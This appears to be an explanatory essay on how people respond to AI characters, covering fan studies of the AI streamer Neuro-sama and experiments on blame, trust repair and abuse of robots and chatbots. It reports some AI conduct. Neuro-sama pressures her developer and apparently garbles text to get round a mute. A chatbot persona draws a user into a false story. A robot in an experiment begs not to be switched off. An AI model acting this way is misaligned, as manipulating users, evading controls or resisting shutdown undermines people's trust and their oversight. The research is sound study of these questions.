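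*I am Neuro, who are you?*, a study by Jessa Lingel and Wanyan Wu, explains why Neuro-sama's errors don't spoil the illusion. They analysed 15 months of her streams, along with discussions in her official fan community. Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* summarises their findings. Vedal runs what he calls development streams, where he debugs Neuro-sama in front of her audience, explains her latest updates and takes suggestions. Viewers who have watched the repairs don't expect her to behave like a person, so a glitch doesn't reveal anything they didn't already know. Lingel thinks the glitches are a large part of Neuro-sama's appeal, because people are trying to work out what AI is and can watch this one develop.

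In one stream, Neuro-sama began asking Vedal whether he loved her, and the chat urged him to "say it back". In another, she told him that if he kept ignoring her she would ignore him too, and viewers asked him to let her speak to them. Lingel and Wu argue that the program, the programmer and the crowd create such emotion together, whether or not she has feelings. The crowd behaves rather like the audience at a children's puppet show, except that thousands of viewers are pressing a real person to respond.

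Audiences show this tolerance in entertainment, where mistakes harm no one and nobody relies on Neuro-sama's arithmetic. They may judge the same error differently in a system that handles their money or their dog's medicine.

### Rule-breaking as autonomy

Fans see more than charm in her misbehaviour. In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) analysed 1,891 comments from a fan-run YouTube channel that posts clips of her streams. About 18.5% of the comments were about moments when she seemed to push against limits, such as language filters and the mute button, or to reflect on her own existence.

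In one clip, Vedal had muted one of the twins, and she garbled her messages, apparently to get him to unmute her without asking outright. A viewer called it "one of the most human things" they had seen from either of them. In another, Neuro-sama misspelled some words, and a viewer wondered whether she had done it on purpose so that a guest couldn't read her subtitles. If so, the viewer wrote, "That's next-level awareness". Language models garble and misspell text for many reasons, and the comments don't show that either case was deliberate.

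Some viewers did the same with her animation. They thought she blushed from embarrassment and followed Vedal around the screen with her eyes. Hu and Freeman describe the blush as mistimed and the eye movements as random.

Many such comments are probably affectionate play. The one that called her "kind of cute" for lagging under a flood of donations was plainly about a computer struggling with its workload. Others are harder to read as play. One asked how complex her systems were and whether they matched a human's. Another asked how long people could go on denying that something is a duck if it walks, swims, flies and quacks like one. Someone else wrote that AI text completion lacks any sense of "Personhood". These people were disagreeing about a fact rather than playing a game together.

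Much of the evidence fits Clark and Fischer's view that people treat social machines as they treat puppets, as depictions of characters. Neuro-sama's fans know how she works, move easily between treating her as a girl and as a program, write parts of her story, and look to her creator, Vedal, when she goes too far. This inventiveness would be odd if social responses to machines were simply automatic.

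The comments about awareness fit less well. When Edgar Bergen's dummy asked a girl to go dancing, nobody learned anything about the dummy, because Bergen had supplied the words. Neuro-sama's words come from the software, so viewers do learn something about it when she cleverly evades a filter, even if they overestimate how much. Carroll (2023), replying to the depiction account in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, points out that interactive depictions conflate the character with the prop that represents it. Neuro-sama is an extreme case because both the character and the prop are AIs. When she asked Vedal whether she would ever be real, the line suited the character, but people also seriously ask that question about the program that produced it.

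Viewers also can't settle the matter by asking Vedal, her developer, because he doesn't write her lines and is sometimes as surprised by them as they are. One viewer remarked that nobody wants to hear an AI developer ask, "When did you learn that?"

The depiction account therefore explains the daughter role better than the arguments about consciousness. A fan can pretend that Neuro-sama is a 14-year-old girl while sincerely wondering whether the program feels anything.

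It is unclear how common the sincere wondering is. Hu and Freeman dropped all comments of 10 words or fewer, which removed most of the jokes and cheers and left comments from people with something to explain. They also sampled less popular clips more heavily to capture a wider range of views. The 18.5% is a share of that sample, so it would be wrong to apply it to her audience.

### Real sadness and real threats

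About 9% of the comments in the same study concerned emotional harm. Some viewers still felt her sad moments after she had moved on to the next joke. One wrote that viewers can't "instantly go from sad to happy like AI". Others disliked how the twins treated human guests. Evil Neuro kept telling a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs, which one viewer found very uncomfortable to watch because the guest's social media suggested she was struggling with her mental health. The joke depended on everyone treating it as make-believe, and the viewer wasn't sure that the guest did.

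The sadness doesn't show that these viewers believed Neuro-sama was suffering, since people also cry at films about fictional characters. But the lingering mood suggests that although viewers can stop pretending whenever they like, their feelings may take longer to fade.

Anger at Vedal is the most serious harm in the comments. One viewer wrote that Vedal had received death threats from someone upset by a computer program. A single comment can't establish that this happened, though Hu and Freeman treat it as an example of a general problem. Neuro-sama and her sister can't be held responsible for how they affect viewers' emotions, so the responsibility falls on Vedal, who often can't predict what they will do.

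A milder version appears in the survey by Ye and colleagues, who asked what had turned casual viewers into regular ones. Some named a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, where many viewers were indignant because they felt she got less than her sister had. One said the controversy had made them a firm member of "the Swarm", as the fans call themselves. Special events of this kind were mentioned as the turning point by 19% of respondents.

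Anger at an AI streamer's developer is ambiguous evidence of how viewers see the character. Angry viewers may see Neuro-sama as a product and hold her developer, Vedal, responsible for it, or they may see her as a mistreated child and him as a bad father. Threats on behalf of a character don't prove that the sender has mistaken fiction for reality, since actors who play villains receive abuse from viewers who know they are actors. Nobody has interviewed the people who were angriest.

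The comments that Wei and colleagues collected suggest that many fans are aware of the developer behind Neuro-sama. Between 3% and 5% expressed some concern about him. The most common worries were about his power over the project, such as whether he might make a bad decision on politics. Others wondered what would happen to Neuro-sama if he became exhausted or fell out with the streamers who appear with her. Fans of ordinary VTubers have the same worries about the performer, but because Neuro-sama is software, her fans worry about the programmer. One fan said they would stop watching if someone else took over from him.

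Twitch also held a human's channel responsible for what an AI said. Hu and Freeman recount that in early 2023 it temporarily banned the channel for "hateful conduct" after Neuro-sama made remarks that included doubts about the Holocaust. The platform had no exemption for speakers without views of their own, though fans might say that her words express nobody's views.

### What knowing she is an AI prevents

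All four studies are about the same character, and their subjects are mostly people who liked her enough to join a fan group or comment on a clip, so viewers who found her creepy or dull are largely missing. TechRadar's *I've spent months tracking AI personalities like Twitch streamer Neuro-sama* argues that her popularity on Twitch is also weak evidence about everyone else, because interest in AI characters doesn't mean that people want them. Only the chat logs record how people behaved towards her, and none of the studies checked whether fans lost sleep, spent more than they could afford or saw less of their friends. None compared fans who knew she was an AI with people who didn't, so the effect of knowing has to be inferred.

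Neuro-sama's clear AI label seems to keep fans from mistaking her for a human, and it makes most of her insults less hurtful. It may also spare her the kind of quarrel that N3on, a human streamer, faced in September 2026. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he announced his "last stream as a human being" and said that an AI version of him would take over, then told his critics that it wasn't AI. His audience had to work out what they were watching, while Neuro-sama's audience has always known that she is an AI. Some of N3on's critics were calling him a sellout, though, and a clear label wouldn't have addressed that complaint.

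Ye and colleagues conclude that telling people "this is AI" is not a sufficient safeguard, because fans who fully understand this still become attached. In a far more painful setting, a user quoted in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* also knew that she was typing to an AI system, but once the chat began, she felt that she was talking to Cameroun, the man it imitated. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) similarly argues that worries about dependency and exploitation remain even if people treat chatbots as fiction.

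Knowing that a speaker is fictional also doesn't show whether what it says is true. Readers pick up both true and false claims about Paris from novels. Tom Roberts says in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* that people know little is morally at stake with imaginary AI characters. But he worries that these characters, which can discuss the day's news and give opinions on it, will seem friendly and convincing.

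In one extreme case, a ChatGPT user named Brooks talked at length with a persona called Lawrence and came to believe its account of their shared adventure, which drew on stock science fiction plots. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) argues that the storytelling helped make Lawrence's claims seem credible because it cast the chatbot as a trustworthy companion and left no room for critical distance. When Brooks confronted it, the chatbot agreed that much of what they had built "was simulated".

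Brooks knew he was using ChatGPT, so he would have learned nothing from a label saying that Lawrence was an AI. His mistake was believing the story. Neuro-sama's fans may have some protection that he lacked, because they watch in a crowd that jokes about her errors, and they can see her programmer fixing the code. The crowd may also do harm. Some viewers complain that the chat has rewarded her for being ruthless and that she has become more so. No study has compared people who watch a character in a group with people who talk to the same character alone, so it is only a guess that an audience helps anyone tell the story from the facts.

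## Forgiveness: how people judge a character's mistakes

Neuro-sama's fans can treat a wrong sum as part of her charm because nothing depends on it. A dog owner who believes Pip about the ibuprofen has more to forgive. Suppose her dog spends two nights in an animal hospital and recovers. A month later, she says the company should never have let a cartoon give advice about drugs, but she holds little against Pip himself. She still finds him sweet, though she would not believe him about medicine again. She still opens the app every week because it stores the dog's vaccination dates and moving them would be a nuisance.

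The owner likes Pip, uses him and barely blames him, but she has stopped trusting him with medicines. Whether she has forgiven him depends on whether forgiveness means blaming a system less for what went wrong, still liking it, still trusting it or still using it. Blame is a judgement about the past, liking is a feeling about the character, and trust is a prediction of how the system will do next time. Use also depends on habit and on what else is available.

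Real users show a similar split between how they rate a system and whether they are willing to use it. *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2010 online survey by Lee and colleagues about a service robot that made a mistake. When the robot offered compensation, such as a refund, people were more satisfied with the service but hesitated to use the robot again. Jones and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a misleading AI advisor, which people often followed despite rating it poorly.

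### A crash that was not the car's fault

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) is the best-known evidence that a character makes people more forgiving of errors. The experiment put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, and others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, with an experimenter explaining its features. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris and a recorded woman's voice gave the explanations. On the second of two courses, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers made the crash almost unavoidable, and only one person, in a normal car, escaped it.

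People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.48) on a measure that combined questionnaire answers with signs of calm during the crash. Iris's passengers had a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled to student raters who watched the videos (d = 0.68 for these two signs together). The two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly, and the calm may have come from a pleasant voice rather than from trust. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire before the crash, so the experiment doesn't show whether their trust survived it.

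After the crash, participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and its manufacturer were, and how much each deserved punishment, including whether the car should be destroyed. They blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.44), but they blamed both more than the normal car, by 0.85 standard deviations for Iris and 1.29 for the nameless car. Letting the car drive itself therefore greatly increased blame, and the name and voice removed about a third of the increase.

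Iris, however, had made no mistake. Waytz and colleagues predicted less blame because the other driver caused the crash, and when one of two drivers is plainly at fault, people excuse the one who seems competent. They acknowledged that their design could not test a crash caused by the participant's own car. Seeming competent would be a weaker excuse there, since no other driver would be at fault. The ibuprofen advice was likewise Pip's own mistake. The blame score also combined blame for the car with blame for the people who made it, so the name may have reduced blame for Iris, her engineers or both.

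### Seeing a mind behind the mistake

Seeing a mind in an AI seems to make people blame it more when it does wrong. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, Minjoo Joo (2024) asked people about cases based on real events in which an AI had committed a moral wrong, and those who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. Two of the three studies experimentally changed how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, so the evidence is not only correlational.

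The likely reason is perceived agency. Few people would call a broken thermometer careless for reading ten degrees too high, because carelessness requires someone who could have thought again.

People can also blame the company for a character's mistakes. In marketing experiments on service failures, customers blamed the company more when a chatbot had failed them than when a human employee had. Who gets blamed matters because Pip can't pay the vet's bill, and an owner who thinks Pip was careless may never ask why the company let him answer questions about drugs.

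A character's status may also affect how people judge its mistakes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* is titled after its finding. On that evidence, people might blame a Pip who introduced himself as a trainee less than they would blame Dr Pip, perhaps because they expect less of a trainee.

### Advice that gets worse

In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less when the advisor was more humanlike, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The difference was larger when people faced more uncertainty.

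A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found little evidence that trust was resilient for any type of advisor. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the share of correct recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero, trust declined differently across the advisors.

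The replication is not conclusive. If the researchers spread the words evenly, each advisor gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability, which left participants little time to form a bond that might withstand errors. Every participant also met all four advisors, so they may have come to expect each one to get worse. Still, a character that protects trust only under favourable conditions is less useful to companies, and less dangerous to users, than the original result suggested.

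Resilient trust is not always good for the user. Someone who forgives one mistake by a system that is right 95% of the time keeps a useful tool. But in these experiments the advisors were eventually wrong every time, and people whose trust fell slowly took longer to notice. Calibrated trust should fall quickly when a system gets much worse.

### Clumsy robots

Mirnig and colleagues tested whether mistakes could make a robot more appealing. NAO, a small humanoid robot, interviewed 45 people and then gave them tasks with Lego bricks. With 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes, including cutting people off, falling silent for 15 seconds, repeating the word "yellow" as if stuck, and telling them to throw three blocks on the floor. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

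People liked the faulty robot more than the flawless one, rating it 4.30 out of 5 compared with 3.93. The researchers had expected this because of the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that a competent person becomes more attractive after a blunder. They thought mistakes would make the robot seem more human and therefore more likeable. But people rated the faulty robot less human-like, at 1.97 compared with 2.33, though the difference was not significant. They rated the two robots about equally intelligent.

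The extra liking must therefore have come from something else, and amusement is a good candidate, since people typically laughed at the errors. The result is also fragile, because it only just reached significance (p = 0.044) and was one of three comparisons. Both groups met the same humanoid robot, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive a character more readily than a plain machine.

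People can like a robot that makes mistakes without relying on it. Mirnig and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made errors, people enjoyed themselves more, but they did worse at the tasks and rated the robot as less competent, reliable and intelligent. In another study Mirnig and colleagues describe, a robot's speech errors early in a conversation tended to make it seem less sincere, while later errors could make it seem more familiar.

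### Angry customers

Unlike participants in the Lego experiment, who needed nothing from the robot, customers who contact a phone company often need help. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that a humanlike chatbot can make matters worse for customers who are already angry.

In the first of five studies, the researchers analysed 461,689 chats between a mobile phone company's chatbot and its customers in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. The chatbot communicated only in text, but she had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer met the same chatbot, so they could not compare her with a plain one. They used customers typing her name as a sign that they were treating her as a person, and measured anger by the share of angry words.

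Among angry customers, those who used the chatbot's name more were less satisfied. *Humanizing Chatbots* (Hadi, 2019), by a member of the team, reports that for other customers humanisation went with greater satisfaction. This evidence is limited because only about 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and customers might type a chatbot's name because they are losing patience. The anger measure also covered the whole chat, so poor service could have caused the anger.

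The four follow-up experiments address most of these problems because the researchers could vary both the chatbot and the customer's mood. Angry people were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot than with a plain one, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it. Crolic and colleagues also report that people who were not angry slightly preferred the humanlike one. They argue that anger matters because it makes people readier to blame and punish others.

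Other experiments have found the reverse on one measure, with customers more likely to avoid a brand after a failure by a less humanlike chatbot. Crolic's customers were also angry when they arrived, whereas the dog owner would become angry only after Pip's mistake. Crolic's results therefore apply most directly to complaints desks.

### High hopes

Crolic and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call an expectancy violation. A name and a face lead people to expect an agent that can understand, plan and solve problems, so when it fails, the shortfall feels larger than it would with a plain text box. Two of the experiments support this account. The humanlike chatbot did not damage angry customers' opinion of the company when it solved their problem, and the harm faded when the researchers lowered people's expectations beforehand. The 2016–17 chatbot in the first study was far less capable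 than current language models, so a humanlike chatbot today should disappoint fewer people.

This explanation seems to conflict with trust resilience. In both, a humanlike form inspires confidence, but that confidence makes a failure damage trust more under this explanation and less under trust resilience. Both effects can occur, as an invented example shows.

Suppose good systems are right 95% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. One owner meets Pip and is 90% sure he is a good system, so she expects him to be right about 92% of the time. Another owner uses a plain text box, thinks it equally likely to be good or poor, and expects it to be right about 78% of the time. Each then catches one mistake. Poor systems make eight times as many mistakes as good ones, so both owners should lower their estimates. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence,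 Pip's owner should now expect him to be right about 79% of the time, and the other owner should expect the text box to be right about 64% of the time.

Pip's owner still trusts her system more, as in de Visser's experiments, but she is also more disappointed because she was surer that the answer would be right. Satisfaction depends on how an outcome compares with what someone expected, while trust is a prediction about the next outcome, so a face can leave a person both less satisfied and more trusting. The face protects trust only briefly, and after a second mistake in a row the two estimates are 64% and 61%.

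A cartoon face is no evidence that a system gives good answers, so her reasoning is flawed from the start. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* makes this point using an automated adviser called SAM, which appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera eye. The researchers predicted that the robot might seem more trustworthy but that people would be no better at judging when to use its advice, since its looks gave them no information about its reliability.

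A company can also lower expectations itself. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) gives the example of Slack's chatbot, which introduced itself as "a simple bot, with only a few tricks". An introduction like this should reduce disappointment, but it may not make people more careful, since they can find the modesty charming and trust the next answer anyway.

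### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a mistake, a system can try to win trust back. Pip could apologise for the advice about ibuprofen, deny that he gave it, explain that he confused dogs with people, or promise to check drug questions more carefully. Researchers call these trust repair strategies.

*Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as responses to a robot's mistakes. People worked on a task with a robot that failed three times and responded the same way each time. No response fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three worked about equally well. After three failures, people may still accept that a robot means well but conclude that it can't do the job.

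How a system responds to its mistakes may matter more than how it looks. When the advisors in de Visser's experiments responded to their errors as a person might, most of the differences between computer, avatar and human disappeared, so a plain computer that handles its mistakes well may keep as much trust as one with a face. In the 2010 survey, people found a robot more competent, liked it more and felt closer to it when it apologised. They were also more willing to use the robot again if it apologised or offered the customer other options.

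Admitting uncertainty beforehand can also help preserve trust. In two online experiments, an artificial teammate advised people who were searching a simulated house, and halfway through it gave them bad advice. Civilians' trust fell less if the advice had come with a measure of uncertainty, and recovered better if the teammate apologised. Neither effect appeared among military participants, though they also trusted the teammate more when it communicated uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty has an advantage over apologising because it warns people before they act on the advice.

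Most of this research used scripted agents, and an apology from a language model is less informative. Language models apologise fluently, and often do so when a user objects to a correct answer, so an owner could infer little from Pip's apology about whether Pip had been wrong. A promise may be even less reliable. Pip can say that he will never recommend ibuprofen again, but a conversation with one owner doesn't normally change the model that answers the next. Neuro-sama's viewers have better reason to trust a fix, because they can watch Vedal change the code.

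### When people are lenient

Recent meta-analyses of customer service help show when people are lenient or harsh, though most of their data compare machines with human staff, not characters with plain systems. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 results from 327 studies. It reported the difference between customers' responses to machines and to people as a correlation, where −0.1 is a small disadvantage for the machine and a positive number means the machine did better.

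For chatbots, the estimated disadvantage was −0.100 when everything else was average, but it became a slight advantage of 0.074 after a bad outcome. For robots, it shrank from −0.200 to −0.046. The researchers suggest that people take a refusal, such as a declined loan, less personally from a machine that seems to be following a procedure. If people are lenient because they don't see the machine as someone, a character that seems more like a person could lose that benefit. The researchers' category of bad outcomes also mixes mistakes with refusals and disappointing offers, and a customer has nothing to forgive when a bank correctly turns down a loan.

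*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) updated the data and examined three kinds of risk. A task has functional risk if the result may fall short of what the customer expects, as with financial advice. It has psychological risk if it could hurt the customer's self-esteem, as when a pupil gives wrong answers to a tutor. It has social risk if bystanders could see the customer look foolish. The table shows how much less warm and competent machines seemed than people.

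| Risk in the task | Warmth, without the risk | Warmth, with it | Competence, without the risk | Competence, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | −0.233 | −0.258 | −0.167 | −0.057 |
| Psychological | −0.266 | −0.189 | −0.163 | 0.026 |
| Social | −0.199 | −0.375 | −0.141 | −0.418 |

All the differences between tasks with and without a risk were significant, except for warmth under functional risk. Machines did better where people feared a poor result or a judgemental listener, and much worse in front of an audience. Miederer and colleagues suggest that customers who struggle with a machine while others watch blame it to protect themselves. An owner alone at home with Pip might therefore judge him more gently than someone struggling with a talking screen in a crowded clinic.

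Functional risk is only the possibility that something might go wrong, and reveals little about how serious the mistake would be. *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust* (2017) provides better evidence on severity, reporting that larger errors by a robot went with larger losses of trust. In a 2016 survey that Mirnig and colleagues describe, people also judged a failed robot less harshly if it asked a human for help or tried another approach, but how much this helped depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk.

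A character's charm may do little to bring customers back after a mistake. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples, totaling 11,053 people, to study why seeing a robot as humanlike affects willingness to use it. Perceived intelligence and usefulness explained more of the link than rapport did. A serious mistake damages both of those impressions, and the owner's fondness for Pip is a poor replacement.

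Gelbrich and colleagues also found that names and looks had separate effects. A name helped chatbots compete with human staff, but a humanlike picture put them at a disadvantage, and figures in the middle of the scale, where cartoons fall, did worst. The team advises companies to use a simple icon for a chatbot and never a cartoonish avatar. This advice would count against Pip, though the finding covers service encounters in general, not only failures.

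About 70% of the studies also asked people to respond to a scenario instead of a real encounter. Some of the leniency towards machines may come from this method, since participants who only read about a chatbot's bad advice don't suffer its consequences. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the gap in responsibility they found was clear only in imagined interactions.

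## Provocation: why people insult, tease and mistreat characters

Provocation means teasing, insulting or mistreating a system to get a reaction or to vent. For example, an angry customer who blames a humanlike chatbot for failing may also insult it. Giving a system a face or a personality may strengthen some of people's reasons for provoking it and weaken others.

A child who tells Pip that cats are better than dogs, hoping for an outraged reply, is teasing him. An owner who calls him a useless idiot after he gives her the wrong clinic address three times is venting, and might have shouted at a satnav for a similar mistake. Someone who describes hurting a dog to make Pip wince is being cruel, because they enjoy his apparent distress.

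Sexual harassment is harder to define for a program that has no wishes to override. In practice, people judge a remark by what it would mean to a person in the same job. By that standard, asking Pip what he looks like naked would be harassment, but flirting with Ani, whose makers designed her to flirt, would not, even if the words were the same.

Testing differs from all of these because the user wants to learn something about the system. An owner who tells Pip that her terrier weighs 900 kilos, to see whether he notices, can stop once she has her answer.

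The timing of hostile messages supports treating venting as separate from attempts to pressure the model. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for hostile wording. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Pressure on the model, such as an order to ignore its rules, was most common in the user's first message (1.14%) and half as common in the second. Insults, threats and swearing became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, they rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. People seem to arrive with a prepared attack but lose their temper gradually. The figures for insults, threats and swearing are only approximate, because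 nearly nine in ten of the swearing messages that Zeng and colleagues checked were not abuse of the model.

Giving an AI system a character could lead people to provoke it less or more. The restraint hypothesis is that people hold back because a character seems able to suffer, while the invitation hypothesis is that a character attracts abuse because it reacts. Pip's wince could therefore make some users stop, while others find it entertaining.

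### Hurting a robot on request

Most evidence for restraint comes from laboratories where an experimenter asks people to harm a robot. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty people at a Dutch university taught word pairs to a robot and raised the voltage after each mistake. The robot shook its arms, asked them to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. All 20 continued to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of participants in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied.

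Participants seemed to pity the robot, but whenever one hesitated, the experimenter talked them into carrying on. Their compliance fits the finding that people feel less guilt towards machines than towards humans. Bartneck and Hu had no silent robot for comparison, so the robot's pleas may still have had some effect. Participants may also have assumed, like the volunteers who followed a robot through smoke, that the researchers wouldn't allow any real harm.

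An earlier experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues, which Bartneck and Hu describe, varied whether people could see the learner, a virtual character. Of the 23 people who could see the character, 17 gave every shock, as did everyone who could not see it. Seeing the character may therefore have restrained a few people, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu asked 25 students to play with a small crawling robot for three minutes and then kill it with a hammer. Some robots followed a flashlight well, while others had one weak sensor and followed it badly. Students hit the "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones. Many seemed to feel bad about it, and one said "The robot is innocent". In the videos with sound, almost everyone giggled or laughed, much as some of Milgram's participants had.

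The difference in hits only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and the number of pieces the robots broke into did not differ significantly. The students may also have thought that a smart robot cost more. Counting hits is an odd way to measure restraint, since someone who pities a robot may want to destroy it with one hard blow.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, came closer to testing a character. They asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug, an insect-like toy, with a mallet, and timed how long each person hesitated. Some first read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Others read a short history of an unnamed "object" that had escaped from the building and behaved oddly since, and the rest read nothing.

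People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting the toy named Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the toy described as an object with a history, compared with 3.5 seconds when there was no story. Whether the toy had been moving made no overall difference. Stories had the clearest effect when the toy was motionless, increasing hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

People might pause because they have just read something strange or because they don't want to break a valuable object, so Darling and colleagues measured empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others. High scorers hesitated for 6.4 seconds and low scorers for 3.6. With the motionless toy, hesitation rose with empathic concern only if the toy came with a story. This makes sympathy a likelier explanation than reluctance to break something valuable. But the effect was only a delay of two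 or three seconds before people did as the experimenter asked, which is much weaker than refusing.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO, planning a week and answering questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on, compared with one of the other 42.

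Most participants (70%) switched the robot off anyway. Of the 13 who left it on, some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of making a mistake, so sympathy can't explain every case.

Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's personality. With some people it joked and talked about its birthday, and with others it was polite and businesslike. The chatty version did not make people significantly more likely to leave it on. Among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer (14.4 seconds against 6.2), perhaps because they hadn't expected it to plead. Response times in that group varied widely, so a few very slow people could have produced much of the gap. If the result applies to Pip, one well-timed plea could protect him more than being charming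 for months.

### Children in a shopping mall

Some children in a Japanese shopping mall mistreated a robot in the hallway without being asked to. They swore at it, repeatedly blocked its path, and kicked and punched it, according to *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* and related work from the same project, by Dražen Brščić, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues.

Over 13 days, Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children whose abuse of a robot had been serious enough to include physical contact. Most thought the robot was humanlike, and most said they abused it out of curiosity about its reactions or for enjoyment. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Seeing the robot as humanlike clearly didn't stop these children, and its reactions were part of the attraction. But the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so they would have missed any who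 left it alone because it seemed humanlike.

Adults may behave similarly with chatbots. Researchers analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, an online text chatbot, and found more verbal aggression and sexual comments when its behaviour seemed more humanlike. Humanlike behaviour could prompt the abuse, or the abuse could make Cleverbot seem more humanlike, because it draws on what earlier users have typed and may answer an insult with a convincingly human one.

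In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Keijsers and Bartneck recorded people's replies to a robot on a screen. The less mind people attributed to the robot, the more aggressive their replies were, but how humanlike it was did not predict aggression. This suggests that giving a character a face is not enough to protect it if people still think it has no mind. The link may also arise partly because people who want to be rude to something can excuse themselves by deciding that it has no mind.

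Two later experiments tested whether persuading people that a robot has a mind reduces abuse, as it should if attributing a mind restrains them. Telling people that a robot could think and feel changed how acceptable they found its mistreatment. But people who had met a robot with that introduction were no less likely to humiliate it when given the chance. Moral judgments about mistreating robots are therefore a poor guide to behavior. The same caution applies to Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, who showed people 16 videos of violence and abuse against a robot or a human and found no significant difference in how moral they judged the acts to be.

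The evidence for the two hypotheses mostly comes from different people. Laboratory participants are often reluctant and act because a researcher asks them to, while the children in the mall acted by choice. A character could restrain most people and still attract more abuse in total. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users of a plain chatbot insult it once each out of frustration. With Pip, only 30 do, because he looks hurt, but another 10 find his reactions funny and insult him ten times each. The number of people who insult the system falls from 50 to 40, but the number of insults rises from 50 to 130. The results would support restraint if a study counted people, and invitation if it counted insults.

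### What people say to deployed chatbots

Records of real conversations show what users do when no experimenter is watching. The most detailed are in *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), for which eight gender studies students labeled 6,837 user remarks to three older systems. These were Alana, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa with a female name and voice; CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger; and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist.

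About 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself, whereas fewer than half of the abusive posts in one Twitter collection addressed the other person directly. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist and 12% attacked the system's intelligence. Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two systems.

This matches a 2012 finding by Sheryl Brahnam and Antonella De Angeli that chatbots presented as female receive more sexualised abuse than male ones. But the three systems differed in much more than gender. Alana held casual conversations by voice, while CarbonBot handled a purchase by text. ELIZA also had a female name, though Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not be enough to evoke a strong gender stereotype. To isolate the effect of a female voice, researchers would have to randomly assign different voices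 to the same chatbot.

It is much harder to say how common such abuse is. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports that about 5% of 600,000 conversations with US customers included abuse, most of it sexually explicit. It also cites figures of 11%, from a 2008 study by De Angeli and Brahnam, and 30%, from another source. Zeng and colleagues estimated that only 0.9% of users' messages mistreated the model. About half of the genuine cases in their keyword search were sexual solicitation or attempts to pressure the model.

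These figures are not evidence of a decline, because some count conversations and others count messages, and a conversation with twenty messages has twenty chances to include an insult. The 5% figure also came from a keyword search, and when Zeng and colleagues checked the matches from their own search, only about 40% were genuine. But they also read 29 messages that their methods had not flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, broadly defined. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that the true rate could be well above 0.9%.

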